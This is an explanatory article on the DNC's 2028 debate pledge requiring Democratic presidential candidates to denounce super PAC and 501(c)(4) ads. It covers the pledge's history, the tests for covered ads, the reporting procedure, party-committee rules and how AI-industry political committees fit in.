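# The DNC's 2028 debate pledge on outside-group ads and the AI industry's political money

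## Super PACs, dark money and the DNC's November 2026 decision

On 23 November 2026 the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the US Democratic Party nationally and sanctions its presidential primary debates, announced that candidates must sign and follow the Presidential Primary Fair Campaign Practices Pledge to take part in the 2028 debates. Signers must denounce certain advertising by two kinds of outside group: super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and 501(c)(4)s, nonprofits that usually don't have to name their donors. The DNC will exclude candidates who refuse to sign, or who sign but fail to issue a denunciation it has called for. Schneid (2026) noted the same day, in *To Debate in 2028, Democrats Will Have to Disavow Dark Money*, that the groups behind the ads can keep spending. Ken Martin, the DNC's chair, called the pledge an "imperfect step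 forward", according to Quarshie (2026) in *DNC's 2028 dark money crackdown has a problem*.

A party picks its presidential nominee through a primary, a series of state contests spread over several months. The votes in each state decide how many delegates each candidate gets at the party's national convention, where the delegates choose the nominee. Because all the candidates belong to the same party, voters cannot use the party label to tell them apart, and many candidates start out barely known outside their own state. Ads can make them better known but are expensive. A debate costs a candidate very little and can put an obscure governor next to a household name in front of a national audience. Schneid calls the official debates a critical way for candidates to gain support and share their priorities. Controlling the debates therefore gives the DNC some leverage over candidates, presumably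 more over obscure ones than famous ones.

### Campaigns, party committees and outside groups

Federal law treats political organisations differently depending on their legal form, and the pledge follows the same distinctions. A presidential campaign is the candidate's own committee. It may accept only a limited sum from each donor and nothing from a corporation's treasury, though candidates may contribute unlimited amounts of their own money. It reports its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which receives spending reports and enforces federal campaign finance law.

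A super PAC may accept donations of any size from people or companies and spend all of the money on ads that urge people to vote for or against a candidate. In exchange, it may not give money to candidates or coordinate its ads with them. If an outside group's contact with a campaign amounts to coordination, the law treats the group's spending as a contribution to the campaign, and contribution limits apply. Election ads made without coordination are called independent expenditures.

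In practice, super PACs often work closely with candidates while remaining technically separate. *DNC limits 2028 primary candidates' ties to big-money groups* (Otterbein, 2026) gives two Democratic examples. In 2012, Barack Obama's team openly promoted a super PAC that backed him. In the 2020 primary, Joe Biden's campaign publicly dropped its opposition to super PACs, and a pro-Biden one started soon afterwards. *What the DNC's 'Fair Campaign Practices' Pledge Means for Super PACs* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a Republican example from the 2024 primary. Never Back Down, the main super PAC behind Ron DeSantis, went well beyond advertising by running a field operation in Iowa and hosting campaign-style events where DeSantis appeared as a "special guest".

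A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is officially a "social welfare" organisation. It may do some election work alongside its other activities, and it usually does not have to disclose who paid for that work. Election spending whose original donors stay hidden is called dark money. Super PACs must disclose their donors, so they are not strictly dark money groups, but those donors can include nonprofits that keep their own donors hidden. If a nonprofit gives $5 million to a super PAC, the super PAC's report lists the nonprofit but not the people who gave to it. Moore (2025), in *DNC Chair Moves to Confront Corporate and Dark Money in 2028 Primaries*, notes that super PACs are nicknamed "gray money" groups for this reason. He adds that donors can route contributions through a series of groups, so the original source may become public only after people have voted.

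The DNC itself uses "dark money" loosely. Its "dark money provisions" cover every super PAC, including one that names all its donors.

Party committees are a party's national, state and local organisations. They raise money under federal limits, as campaigns do, and may work openly with candidates.

| Organisation | What it may raise for federal elections | What it may spend | What it must disclose |
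|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | Limited sums per donor; no corporate treasury money; unlimited money from the candidate | All it has, under the candidate's direction | Its donors, to the FEC |
| Super PAC | Unlimited sums, from people or companies | Unlimited sums on its own ads; no gifts to candidates, no coordination with them | Its donors, to the FEC, though a donor may be a group that hides its own funders |
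| 501(c)(4) | Unlimited sums | Some election work, without coordination | Usually not its donors |
| Party committee | Limited sums per donor | Ads and events, including work done together with candidates | Its donors, to the FEC |

About half of the pledge's text deals with party committees, the last row of the table, though most coverage has been about super PACs. The DNC's web page explaining the rule, *2028 Democratic Primary Process*, states two goals, the first of which is to keep party committees neutral because they play a large part in selecting delegates. Until there is a presumptive nominee, campaigns may not enter joint fundraising agreements with party committees, under which the two raise money together and divide it. Campaigns also may not request or approve ads by state or local parties that promote them or oppose a rival. They can still attend and promote party events.

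The other stated goal is to limit the influence of dark money and outside spending. The main tool for this is the denunciation, a uniform statement that the DNC supplies and the candidate completes. Zhang (2026), in *DNC Mandates 2028 Presidential Hopefuls Reject Dark Money for Debate Eligibility*, reports that campaigns also may not ask super PACs or 501(c)(4)s to spend on their behalf.

### From two refusals to a rule

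Four years earlier, the DNC would not vote on the subject. In September 2022 Judith Whitmer, who chaired the Nevada Democratic Party, brought a resolution to the DNC's Resolutions Committee, which chooses the proposals that go to the full membership. Her resolution went much further than the 2026 pledge. It would have banned dark money in all Democratic primaries, including congressional ones, and set up procedures to investigate candidates' committees and possibly discipline them, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams (2022). Outside groups had spent heavily against progressive candidates in that year's congressional primaries.

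James Zogby, a longtime DNC member who helped draft the resolution, spoke for it alongside Whitmer and described the meeting in *The DNC Moves to Block Debate on Dark Money* (Zogby, 2022). After Whitmer made her case, the chair asked whether any member wanted to put the resolution to a vote. None of the roughly two dozen members in the room spoke up, so the resolution failed for lack of a motion. Common Dreams (2023) quoted that account and also reported Zogby's suspicion that the DNC's leadership had pressured the members. That suspicion is an inference by a sponsor whose resolution failed, but the members' silence is better attested, since it happened again. Whitmer made a second attempt in Philadelphia on 2 February 2023, and R.L. Miller, another DNC member, reported that once more nobody on the committee dared to move the resolution.

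In 2022, shortly before it let Whitmer's resolution die, the committee approved a milder text condemning dark money that runs against the donors' own values and principles. It is unclear what that text would have required of anyone.

Martin, previously the head of Minnesota's Democratic party, won the DNC chair on 1 February 2025 with strong support from state parties. That June, Senator Bernie Sanders and seven Democratic senators wrote to Martin and to Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, asking them to ban super PAC and dark money from Democratic primaries. The Arizona and North Carolina state parties adopted their own resolutions the same month. Jaime Harrison, who had chaired the DNC during both refusals, said party rules could not bind super PACs and told the senators to "just pass a damn bill", as Moore reported.

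Martin brought his own resolution to the DNC's summer meeting in Minneapolis in August 2025. The Resolutions Committee approved it unanimously, which Common Dreams called a stark contrast with the committee's earlier refusals, and the full DNC of around 450 members also passed it. The resolution declared the party committed to "eliminating unlimited corporate and dark money" in its presidential nominating process, starting with the 2028 cycle, but set no binding rules for candidates. It created a reform panel to propose "real, enforceable steps" and report by the summer 2026 meeting. It also acknowledged that only Congress, and ultimately a constitutional amendment, could solve the problem permanently. This referred to the obstacle posed by *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that opened the way to unlimited independent spending.

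The draft did not explicitly mention super PACs. Moore asked at the time whether it would cover a super PAC funded by a billionaire's personal money, which is neither corporate nor necessarily dark, and whether a trade association's money would count as corporate. Under the pledge, the answer depends on the legal form of the group that pays for the ad. The pledge covers a billionaire's super PAC but not a trade association that buys ads in its own name, even if corporations supply nearly all its income. The resolution was meant to address corporate and undisclosed money, but the resulting rule applies to two types of organisation instead. The overlap is large, but corporate money will fairly often fall outside the pledge.

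The reform panel, by then called the Task Force on Reforms, delivered its recommendations to Martin in late June 2026. *The DNC Fight to Ban Dark Money in Presidential Primaries* (Moore, 2026) reports, citing task force members, that the recommendations would require candidates to disavow independent expenditures in the primary by signing a version of the "People's Pledge" used in some earlier races. The DNC did not present the recommendations to its members at the August meeting in Austin, despite the deadline in the resolution. A DNC official said that other panels were still considering the proposal, that the deadline had been aspirational and that the recommendations were not binding. The official described the task force's job as "brainstorming". In October, Martin promised to finish the work in the coming months.

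He finished it about six weeks later, soon after midterm elections in which Democrats had done very well. The timing was probably deliberate. A person close to Martin told Otterbein that the party wanted to "double down on successful messaging from the midterms" against dark money and corruption. The DNC also had a practical reason to move quickly, since most of the likely candidates expected to rely on super PACs and it had told Moore that candidates would hear about the rules before they announced their campaigns. The conditions look less like an unfair surprise in November 2026 than they would have in the middle of the race.

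Moore (2026), in *DNC Ties 2028 Debate Stage to a Pledge Against Dark Money*, calls the result the first enforceable plan the DNC has released to curb this spending in its presidential primary. The plan is much narrower than what Whitmer had asked for, since it excludes House and Senate primaries and the general election. Sanders congratulated Martin and in the same statement asked the party to extend the rule to congressional races. Harrison, the former sceptic, is on the DNC's list of supporters, though in his statement he praises the "debate framework" as a whole and does not mention the pledge by name.

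### Who decided, and under what power

The pledge comes from the DNC as an organisation, under Martin's chairmanship. The members' August 2025 vote committed the party to act but did not adopt this text. The DNC's rule page lists an August 2026 vote by the full membership on the early-state calendar, but none on the pledge.

The DNC bases its authority on the party's Charter, which it reads as empowering it to provide "a code of fair campaign practices" for presidential candidates and campaigns. That reading is slightly generous, at least for the Charter's older wording. Under Article Nine, Section 9, as reproduced in a set of proposed amendments (DNC, 2018), the DNC "shall maintain and publish" such a code, which "shall be recommended for observance" by everyone who campaigns as a Democrat. A candidate may decline a recommendation, but the DNC can enforce this one through its control of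 its own debates. A Democrat who rejects the pledge can still run for president but cannot appear in a DNC debate.

### The debate calendar and the other conditions of entry

The DNC (2026) plans 12 debates, five in 2027 and seven in 2028. The first two will be in June and July 2027. The debates tied to the early-voting states will all be in 2028, and the last debate should be in March 2028, although the DNC reserves the right to change the schedule. Minyon Moore, the DNC's senior adviser for debates, and Roger Lau, its executive director, lead the planning committee, which includes veterans of several rival 2020 campaigns.

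To qualify for the debates, candidates must sign the pledge and show support through polling and other objective measures, such as grassroots fundraising. In January 2027, the DNC will publish the exact thresholds for the first two debates, along with their dates, places and media partners. The DNC expects a large field. CBS News' *Democrats announce plans for 12 debates starting in June for 2028 race* describes the contest as wide open, and the early debates may run over two consecutive nights, with a random draw to divide the field and a cap of 20 candidates in all. Before each debate, the media partners will announce who has qualified, based partly on compliance with the pledge.

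Two other rules of conduct apply, one of which concerns the calendar. Under Rule 21 of the party's Delegate Selection Rules, candidates may not take part or campaign in a state contest that moves into the early window without the DNC's approval. In June 2026, the DNC's Rules and Bylaws Committee voted for stronger penalties on this point (DNC, 2026). Rule 21 also requires candidates to denounce efforts that others make on their behalf in such contests, so the pledge is not the only DNC measure that asks candidates to disown outside help.

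The other rule protects the DNC's monopoly on debates. Candidates may appear at town halls and forums where only one of them is on stage at a time. If two or more share a stage, in person or by video, and answer questions, the DNC counts the event as an unsanctioned debate and bars the participants from its future debates. The announcement mentions no way for them to regain eligibility, but Moore explains that a candidate who breaks the pledge can return by complying with it.

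The ban on rival debates is important to the pledge because it makes exclusion from the official debates a more serious penalty. Otherwise, a candidate whom the DNC had excluded could accept a television network's invitation to debate the others elsewhere. Under the ban, any opponent who accepted the same invitation would forfeit the official debates too.

### Where AI comes in

AI committees spent heavily in the 2026 Democratic primaries, only months before the announcement. Here, "AI committee" means a super PAC or nonprofit set up mainly to influence AI policy through elections, whether it favours lighter or stricter regulation. There is very little evidence that the DNC wrote the pledge with these committees in mind, despite the timing.

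The DNC's rule page names no industry, only "special interests". Martin's statement on the day was about the midterm victories and a fair process. The DNC's *WTAS* (2026) (short for "what they're saying") collects eight endorsements, from Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren to the campaign finance group End Citizens United. The supporters complain of billionaires, corruption and corporate dark money, and none of them mentions AI. The closest link to AI is a remark to Otterbein by the person close to Martin about "the corruption of [Elon] Musk and other ultra-wealthy special interests". Musk does run an AI business, but the complaint was about rich people's influence and would apply equally if he didn't. The earlier history doesn't show a link to AI either. When Moore described the surge of outside money in Democratic primaries in August 2025, the big spenders he named were the cryptocurrency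 industry and the American Israel Public Affairs Committee.

Some people at the DNC may well have been thinking about AI money by November 2026, given the primaries they had just watched. On the public record, though, the pledge covers AI committees only because of how they are organised. If an AI committee is a super PAC or a 501(c)(4) and buys ads for or against a Democrat in the presidential primary, it creates the same duty to denounce as a group funded by oil companies or a single rich donor.

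## Which ads a candidate must denounce

Apart from ads by party committees, which have a separate rule, a candidate who has signed the pledge has to denounce an ad only if the answer to all of these questions is yes:

1. Spender: did a super PAC or a 501(c)(4) pay for the ad?
2. Medium: did it run on television, radio, digital media or a billboard, or arrive by mail?
3. Message: does it promote a Democratic candidate in the presidential primary, or oppose one?

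If the answer to any of the questions is no, the rule doesn't cover the ad. The questions condense the DNC's rule page, and the pledge has nearly the same wording. As Greenwood quotes it, candidates must denounce groups that buy ads in any of these media "promoting my presidential primary candidacy" or opposing a Democratic rival's candidacy.

The DNC's press announcement describes the pledge more loosely, as a commitment to "denounce dark money spending in our primary". A reader relying on that summary might expect candidates to denounce an ad from a company with secret owners, which the pledge doesn't cover.

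Even if the answer to all three questions is yes, a candidate doesn't have to act immediately. Hornedo (2026) explains in *When the Rules Meet Reality* that the duty begins once the DNC notifies the campaign of a report about the ad. Until then, the candidate can stay silent and remain in good standing.

### Who paid for the ad

The DNC identifies a 501(c)(4) by its tax status. It defines a super PAC as a "federal political committee" whose money is exempt from federal contribution limits and from bans on certain sources, such as corporate treasuries.

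All other outside spenders are exempt. Moore lists four kinds:

- limited liability companies (LLCs), which often don't have to reveal their owners
- trade associations, which fall under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code
- labour unions, under section 501(c)(5)
- corporations that buy ads directly

The list is Moore's. The DNC names none of these and exempts any organisation that is neither a 501(c)(4) nor a super PAC. That wording also exempts some spenders missing from Moore's list, including ordinary political action committees (PACs), which take only contributions within the federal limits, and rich individuals who buy ads in their own names, as federal law allows. A candidate would have to denounce ads promoting them if a rich individual gave a super PAC $20 million to run them, but not if he bought the same ads himself.

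The pledge deals with party committees separately. If a state party mails out a leaflet promoting a presidential candidate without the campaign's request or approval, the candidate must denounce the leaflet as if a super PAC had sent it. If the campaign did request or approve the leaflet, it must refund the party's money. The three questions don't cover the duty to denounce the leaflet, because a state party is neither a super PAC nor a 501(c)(4).

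### Where the ad ran

The pledge lists only a few media, all of them advertising. Moore gives text messages, door-to-door canvassing and robocalls as examples of what it doesn't cover. A longtime Democratic operative told Greenwood that the focus on advertising matters because some super PACs, such as the pro-DeSantis group Never Back Down, have expanded into field operations. Under the DNC's wording, a candidate would have had to denounce the group's television ads but not its door-knocking in Iowa.

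Moore is probably right that text messages are exempt, though they are the most debatable of his examples because a text is digital in the everyday sense. "Digital advertising" more naturally means space that a group buys on a website or an app, which would also exempt email.

The list also omits print newspapers. Read literally, the pledge covers an ad on a newspaper's website but not the same ad in its print edition. That looks like an oversight, and probably a harmless one, given how little campaigns now spend on print. Ads on streaming services are covered because they count as either television or digital.

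### What the ad is about

An ad can meet the message test by promoting a candidate or by opposing one, and who must denounce it depends on which it does. If the ad promotes a candidate, only that candidate must denounce it. If it opposes a candidate, all of that candidate's Democratic opponents must denounce it, including those who gain nothing from the attack. If an ad praises one contender and attacks another, everyone in the field except the person attacked must therefore denounce it.

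Ads that target only Republicans are exempt. Otterbein describes this as an exemption for organisations that attack Republicans without backing a particular Democrat. A super PAC can run any number of ads against a Republican president without a candidate having to denounce them. But if an ad closes with a line about the Democratic governor who can beat him, the governor has to denounce it.

The pledge also doesn't cover general election work. The DNC says that throughout the primary, outside groups and party committees are free to raise money and "build infrastructure" for the general election. For example, a super PAC could register voters in swing states all primary season.

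It is less clear when the primary ends for the purposes of the pledge. The limits on party help no longer apply once a candidate becomes the presumptive nominee, but the DNC's page has no matching clause for outside groups. Read strictly, the pledge might still cover a super PAC's ad for the presumptive nominee in May 2028. This would rarely matter, because the DNC plans to hold its last debate in March and the candidate would probably have no debates left to miss.

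### Ads from before the launch

A candidate must also denounce ads that ran before their campaign began, if someone reports them and the DNC finds that they meet the test. This applies even though the candidate hadn't yet signed the pledge. Without this rule, a super PAC could spend heavily on ads in the weeks before a planned announcement, and the candidate would never have to denounce them. The rule covers advertising, so fundraising alone before the launch doesn't trigger it.

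The DNC gives no earliest date, so the rule, read literally, covers even ads that ran before 23 November 2026, when nobody had yet seen the pledge. The message test limits the rule mainly to ads that already treated somebody as a presidential contender. If a super PAC helped a governor win re-election in 2026, for example, its ads promoted her candidacy for governor, so she wouldn't have to denounce them when she entered the presidential race.

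The rule is harder to apply to attack ads. If a super PAC attacks a declared candidate in April, a rival who joins the race in June becomes one of the target's opponents and must denounce the ad if another campaign reports it. The duty is less clear if the April ad attacked a governor who declared only in June. She was nobody's opponent when the ad ran, so her rivals could argue that it opposed no candidacy. But the DNC refers to spending before "a candidate's launch" without specifying whose, and the phrase fits her launch as well as theirs. The wording slightly favours requiring her rivals to denounce the ad once she is in the race.

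A candidate who enters late could therefore have to denounce several groups in the first weeks. Candidates have to denounce each group only once, however many ads it has run.

### Six invented ads

Suppose that Senator Brandt and Mayor Cruz are running for the Democratic nomination and have signed the pledge. Governor Adler hasn't declared yet.

1. A super PAC called Draft Adler buys online video ads urging the governor to run for president. She declares two months later and signs the pledge. She must denounce the ads if another campaign reports them. The message test decides this case, together with the pre-launch rule. Adler could object that the ads promoted no candidacy, since she had none at the time. That argument would leave the pre-launch rule with almost nothing to do, so the DNC would probably reject it. If she never runs, she owes nothing.

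2. A teachers' union pays for a television ad endorsing Brandt. She doesn't have to denounce it, because the ad fails the spender test: a union is a 501(c)(5). If the union gave the same money to a super PAC and the super PAC bought the ad, she would.

3. A super PAC hires 200 people to knock on doors for Cruz. He has nothing to denounce, because canvassing fails the medium test. The canvassers can also leave a leaflet on every doorstep. If the super PAC posted that leaflet to the same addresses, it would be mail advertising and Cruz would have to denounce it.

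4. A 501(c)(4) mails voters a flyer attacking Brandt's record on housing. It mentions no other candidate. Cruz must denounce it, and so must Adler once she has joined the race and signed. The spender and the medium both qualify, and the message test decides the case because opposing one Democrat is enough. Brandt herself owes nothing.

5. A super PAC runs a television ad about a Republican senator who wants to be president. No Democrat appears in it or gets a mention. Nobody has to denounce it, because it fails the message test.

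6. A super PAC run by Republicans buys radio ads against Brandt a week before a Democratic primary, hoping for a weaker opponent in November. Cruz must denounce the ads, although he plainly had nothing to do with them. The message test decides this one too. The exemption for ads about Republicans depends on whom the ad targets, and the spender's own party is irrelevant.

### Where the wording leaves room for doubt

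Issue ads, which praise or criticise a politician over a policy without telling anyone how to vote, are likely to cause the most arguments. A typical one might thank Senator Brandt for cutting the price of insulin and give her office's phone number. 501(c)(4) groups have a particular reason to run such ads, since election work can't be their main activity.

The pledge covers ads "promoting" a candidacy, which is broader than asking for votes. The legal term "independent expenditure" is narrower and applies only to spending that expressly urges a candidate's election or defeat. Task force members said the panel's June recommendations were about independent expenditures, but the DNC's rule page doesn't limit the duty to them. A 2002 federal statute similarly regulates state party ads that promote or support a federal candidate, whether or not they ask for a vote. The Supreme Court found the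 words "promote" and "support" clear enough in *McConnell v. FEC* (2003).

The word "candidacy" supports a narrower reading, because an ad can make a senator look good without promoting her run for president. If the insulin ad ran only in Brandt's home state while the Senate was debating the bill, she would have a decent case that it was about the bill. That case would be very weak if the ad ran in an early-voting state she doesn't represent. The wording favours exempting the first ad and covering the second, but it is little help with an ad that runs nationwide.

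It is also unclear whether the rule covers paid influencers. The DNC wants to bring "creators and influencers into the debate process", but its rule page doesn't mention them or define "digital". If a super PAC pays someone with a large following to post a video praising Cruz, the wording probably covers the video, because paid promotion on a digital platform is advertising in the ordinary sense. The case for coverage is stronger if the group also pays the platform to show the video to more people.

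The pledge is harder to apply to a group that pays influencers a monthly retainer, or flies them to a conference, and lets them post what they like. The wording probably doesn't cover this, because it is difficult to call it spending on advertising. Rival campaigns would also struggle to spot the arrangement, since the payment may not be visible in the post.

Some PACs, which election lawyers call hybrid PACs, keep two accounts under a single FEC registration. One takes limited contributions and can give money to candidates. The other takes unlimited contributions and pays for independent ads. The DNC's definition of a super PAC clearly covers ads paid for from the unlimited account. Ads from the limited account are less certain, because an ordinary PAC could spend the same kind of money on ads without candidates having to denounce them. But the DNC defines a super PAC by what the committee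 does, and a hybrid PAC as a whole raises and spends money outside the federal limits. On that wording, all of its ads count, whichever account pays for them. A candidate who didn't want to denounce an ad from the limited account would have to persuade the DNC to apply the definition to the account rather than the whole committee.

Some political groups register only with a state, usually because they were set up to influence state elections. If such a group is a 501(c)(4), the pledge covers its ads, because that status comes from federal tax law and does not depend on where the group files its campaign reports. If it is only a state PAC, the words "federal political committee" suggest that its ads are exempt, even if it accepts unlimited donations.

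A state PAC that relied heavily on that exemption might lose it. Under federal law, a group whose major purpose is to influence federal elections generally has to register with the FEC once it raises or spends more than $1,000 in a year for that purpose. A state PAC devoted to presidential ads could therefore legally be a federal political committee even if it hadn't registered. The DNC's page doesn't specify whether its definition depends on a group's registration or on its legal obligations, so the DNC would have to decide. A state PAC that bought a few presidential ads alongside its usual work would have a much stronger claim to the exemption.

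## Reporting an ad, getting a ruling and staying in the debates

A covered ad has no effect on anyone's place in the debates until a campaign reports it. The DNC's rule page describes a procedure with these steps:

1. The candidate signs the pledge. Signing is a condition of entry to the debates, and it also gives the campaign the right to report ads.
2. The campaign names one person to send reports to the DNC and receive reports from it.
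3. That person reports an ad. Voters, journalists and watchdog groups can't do this, and neither can the campaign of a candidate who hasn't signed.
4. The DNC evaluates the report. For an outside group's ad, this means deciding whether the spender, the medium and the message all meet the pledge's tests.
5. If they do, the DNC notifies the campaigns that have to denounce the ad: the supported candidate's or, for an attack, those of all the target's Democratic opponents. The DNC promises to give this notice ahead of each debate's qualifying period.
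6. Each of those campaigns completes the denunciation, a uniform statement that the DNC supplies.
7. The DNC keeps a public tracker on its website, showing all the complaints, the status of each one and the denunciations.
8. The media partners announce who has qualified for the debate. A candidate who has missed the deadline for a denunciation stays out until they make it.

The DNC refers to ads that "violate" the pledge, which is a little confusing because super PACs haven't signed it and a candidate does nothing wrong when a group buys an ad. The candidate breaks the pledge only by failing to denounce the ad in time. If a rival reports a super PAC that supports Mayor Cruz, the report isn't an accusation against Cruz, though it may well look like one on the tracker. The tracker will show every complaint, so it should include those the DNC rejects.

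It is also unclear when the duty to denounce begins. Hornedo, a lawyer, says it begins when the DNC notifies a campaign of a report. The DNC's page suggests it begins slightly later, after the DNC has reached a finding, because campaigns are to complete the statement "upon notification of spending that violates the pledge". Moore likewise says the duty begins once a campaign has reported an ad and the DNC agrees. The later date is fairer to candidates, because under the earlier one a rival could force a denunciation by filing even a weak report.

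### Who has a reason to report

Any rival has a reason to report an ad that supports Cruz, because the report may embarrass him and has no downside for the rival. But if a super PAC attacks Senator Brandt and Cruz reports the ad, he has to denounce it, because he is one of her opponents. Only Brandt can report the ad without having to denounce it, so most reports of attack ads will probably come from the candidate attacked.

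This gives candidates a second, weaker reason to sign. The DNC's rule on attack ads covers attacks on any Democratic presidential primary candidate, including those who haven't signed. But a candidate who hasn't signed can't report an attack and would have to rely on a rival to do it, which few rivals would volunteer to do.

Outsiders can still help indirectly. If a reporter finds a mailing that no campaign has noticed, a campaign can read the story and file a report.

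### Reports that miss the deadline

The DNC will set a reporting deadline for each debate. If a campaign files a report after the deadline, the report counts towards qualification for the next debate instead.

Suppose the deadline for the July 2027 debate is 25 June. On 26 June a super PAC starts running ads for Cruz, and a rival reports them the same day. Cruz can take part in the July debate without denouncing the ads. If the next debate is in September, they could run for most of the summer before he has to denounce them.

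The delay should be much shorter once voting starts, because the DNC plans only three debates between August and December 2027 but seven between January and March 2028, roughly one every two weeks. A super PAC that wanted to delay its candidate's denunciation as long as possible would therefore do best to start its ads just after a deadline in 2027.

The timing also means that a report made after the deadline for the last debate, which is planned for March 2028, would not affect any debate. State primaries usually continue until June, so a new super PAC could start advertising in April without putting any candidate at risk of exclusion, unless the DNC added a debate.

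### Exclusion and return

Exclusion under the pledge lasts only until the candidate complies, and Hornedo describes the same sanction for all of the pledge's duties. For an outside group's ad, the candidate complies by making the required statement, so an excluded candidate could presumably become eligible again within minutes of deciding to make it.

It is less clear whether they could rejoin the debate they had just been excluded from. Suppose Cruz misses his deadline on a Monday, the media partners announce the line-up without him on Wednesday, and he completes the statement on Thursday. Moore describes the bar as lasting until the candidate complies, which suggests Cruz could appear in that weekend's debate. But the DNC describes compliance as part of qualification, which suggests he would have to wait for the next one.

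Rule 21, the DNC's rule against campaigning in state contests that break the early calendar, is much harsher. A candidate who violates the early-window rules can't take part in DNC debates or win delegates in any early-window contest, according to Frontloading HQ (2026), a site that follows the primary calendar. The party strengthened these penalties in the summer and added a provision to stop itself from backtracking on them.

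The DNC's page on the pledge mentions no loss of delegates and no bar on backtracking. The DNC has also said it will keep adjusting the debate process as the race develops, though "always transparently". It therefore has more room to relent when a candidate fails to denounce an ad than when a candidate makes an illegal campaign stop.

That room could become a problem if a prominent candidate refused to make the statement. Rahmanan (2026), in *Progressives have seized the DNC's rulebook*, argues that the DNC would lose either way. If it excluded the candidate, it could be accused of favouring those who already agree with the rule, and if it gave in, the pledge could become a formality. Such refusals will probably be rare. Rahmanan also points out that candidates can denounce the spending and still benefit from it, so a candidate who wants to debate has little to gain by refusing.

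### One statement per group

Candidates have to denounce a given organisation's spending only once, so the pledge can require only a small number of statements.

In a hypothetical field of 12 candidates, A to L, all have signed the pledge. One super PAC runs a series of ads, a campaign reports each one, and the DNC agrees with every report.

| The super PAC's ad | Who has a new duty | Statements so far |
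|---|---|---|
| Attacks A | B to L | 11 |
| Attacks B | A | 12 |
| Promotes C | Nobody | 12 |
| Attacks A again, with ten times the money | Nobody | 12 |

After the first ad, every candidate except A has to denounce the super PAC. The second ad attacks B. Of B's opponents, the ten candidates from C to L have already denounced the super PAC, so only A still has to. After that, no ad by this super PAC can create a new duty for any candidate.

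One group can therefore cause at most as many statements as there are candidates. With several groups, the maximum is the number of candidates multiplied by the number of groups. Five groups and 12 candidates can produce at most 60 statements, whether the groups spend $1 million between them or $500 million. The real number would usually be lower, because a group that only promotes C produces one statement and a group that only attacks A produces 11.

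Once a candidate has denounced a group, the pledge doesn't require the candidate to do anything more when the group runs another ad. If a super PAC spends $100,000 on its first ad for C and $40 million on later ones, a single statement from C covers all of it. Any deterrent effect therefore applies almost entirely to the decision to start advertising. A donor considering giving another $10 million to a group that C has already denounced needn't worry about causing C more trouble with the DNC.

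The DNC doesn't explain why it chose this rule, but requiring candidates to denounce every ad separately would be hard to administer. In a field of 12, five groups with 40 attack ads each would produce 2,200 statements (200 ads × 11 candidates). Voters would probably stop paying attention long before the last one. A compromise might be to require a new statement each month, or each time a group's spending passed a certain level. Either would make continued spending more awkward for the candidate without giving the DNC too many forms to process.

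The order of the ads also matters. Suppose a super PAC wants to promote C. If it starts with an ad praising him, he alone has to denounce it, and reporters will notice that he has disowned his supporters. But if the group starts with a small online ad attacking A, eleven candidates would denounce the group together, and C's statement would look routine. On a literal reading of the rule, the group could then spend the rest of its money promoting C, and he would not have to make another statement.

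Splitting the same money among more groups has the opposite effect. If donors use ten super PACs instead of five, the maximum number of statements rises from 60 to 120, so donors who want to save a candidate trouble should put their money into one large group. An opponent could also set up several small super PACs that claim to support C and have each buy one cheap ad. C would have to complete a separate statement for every group, and missing one would put his place in the next debate at risk.

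The once-per-group rule also limits what the tracker can show. Once all the candidates have denounced a super PAC, they have little reason to report its later ads. The tracker should show fairly well which groups have entered the primary, but it may show very little about how much they went on to spend. An observer would need the groups' FEC reports for that.

### Party money

The pledge's rules on party committees use the same reporting procedure, but some of the remedies are much more expensive. They depend on what the campaign did:

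| What happened | What the campaign must do |
|---|---|
| A state or local party ran an ad that the campaign requested or approved | Refund the party committee and give the DNC proof |
| A state or local party ran an ad without the campaign's authorisation | Denounce the spending |
| The campaign entered a joint fundraising agreement with a party committee | End the agreement; all participants refund every contribution they received under it |

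Under a joint fundraising agreement, a donor writes one cheque to a joint committee, which divides the money among the participants by an agreed formula. Each share must stay within the limit on what the donor can give that participant. In the 2025–2026 election cycle, a person could give a candidate $3,500 per election and a state party's federal account $10,000 a year. Hornedo explains that a joint agreement is attractive to a campaign because a donor who had already given the candidate the maximum could give the state party another $10,000 a year in response to the same appeal.

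The DNC wants party committees to stay neutral, and it also wants to avoid "cannibalizing" money that the party could spend with its nominee in the general election. That second concern became more pressing on 30 June 2026. In *NRSC v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down the federal caps on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates, on First Amendment grounds. According to Hornedo, election lawyers thought the ruling would lead to more joint fundraising.

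A candidate might get less from such an agreement in the primary than the ruling suggests. As Hornedo reads the law, the ruling freed party spending connected with general elections. In a primary, party spending coordinated with a candidate generally counts as a contribution, and a state party may contribute only $5,000 per election. The party could try to spend independently instead, but it would struggle to show that it was independent of a candidate it had raised the money with. Hornedo thinks the main benefit before the nomination would come from sharing costs, because the participants split the joint committee's fundraising expenses, which can include paid appeals that feature the candidate.

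If he is right, the pledge's ban on requested ads adds fairly little to federal law, and the ban on joint fundraising is the more important restriction. A state party could lawfully spend at most $5,000 on ads at a candidate's request during the primary, and the pledge reduces that to zero. Even if all 50 state parties had spent the limit on the same candidate, the total would have been $250,000, which is small for a presidential campaign.

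The remedies differ just as much. Suppose Brandt asks a state party to send out a $4,000 mailing and a rival reports it. She has to pay the party $4,000 and prove that she has done so. Unless she misses a debate, she is no worse off than if she had paid for the mailing herself. Suppose instead that Cruz and a state party raise $3 million together, with $1 million going to his campaign and $2 million to the party. To restore his eligibility, both have to return all of it. If the party has already spent its share, Cruz's place in the debates depends on whether it can raise enough to return the $2 million.

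Rivals should find it easy to prove that a joint fundraising agreement exists, because joint committees register with the FEC. Proving that a campaign requested an ad is much harder, since the request may have been a single phone call. The campaign also has a reason to deny the request, because an authorised ad requires a refund, while an unauthorised one requires only a denunciation.

### What remains unsettled

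As of early December 2026, the DNC's rule page omits many details. The DNC says it will publish the full reporting process on its website, which may fill some of the gaps before the first debate in June 2027. Experts told Schneid that the requirement raises questions about enforcement, and the missing details are one reason to agree with them.

The DNC has promised to announce the reporting deadlines "in the coming months". It also doesn't specify on its page how long a campaign will have to complete a denunciation after receiving notice. A week would be enough for almost any campaign. With only a day, a small campaign could miss a message to its one representative and lose its place in a debate over an ad it had never seen, particularly if a rival had filed a dozen reports at the last minute. A reporting deadline set long before a debate carries the opposite risk, because it gives groups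 more time to run new ads that no candidate must denounce until the next debate.

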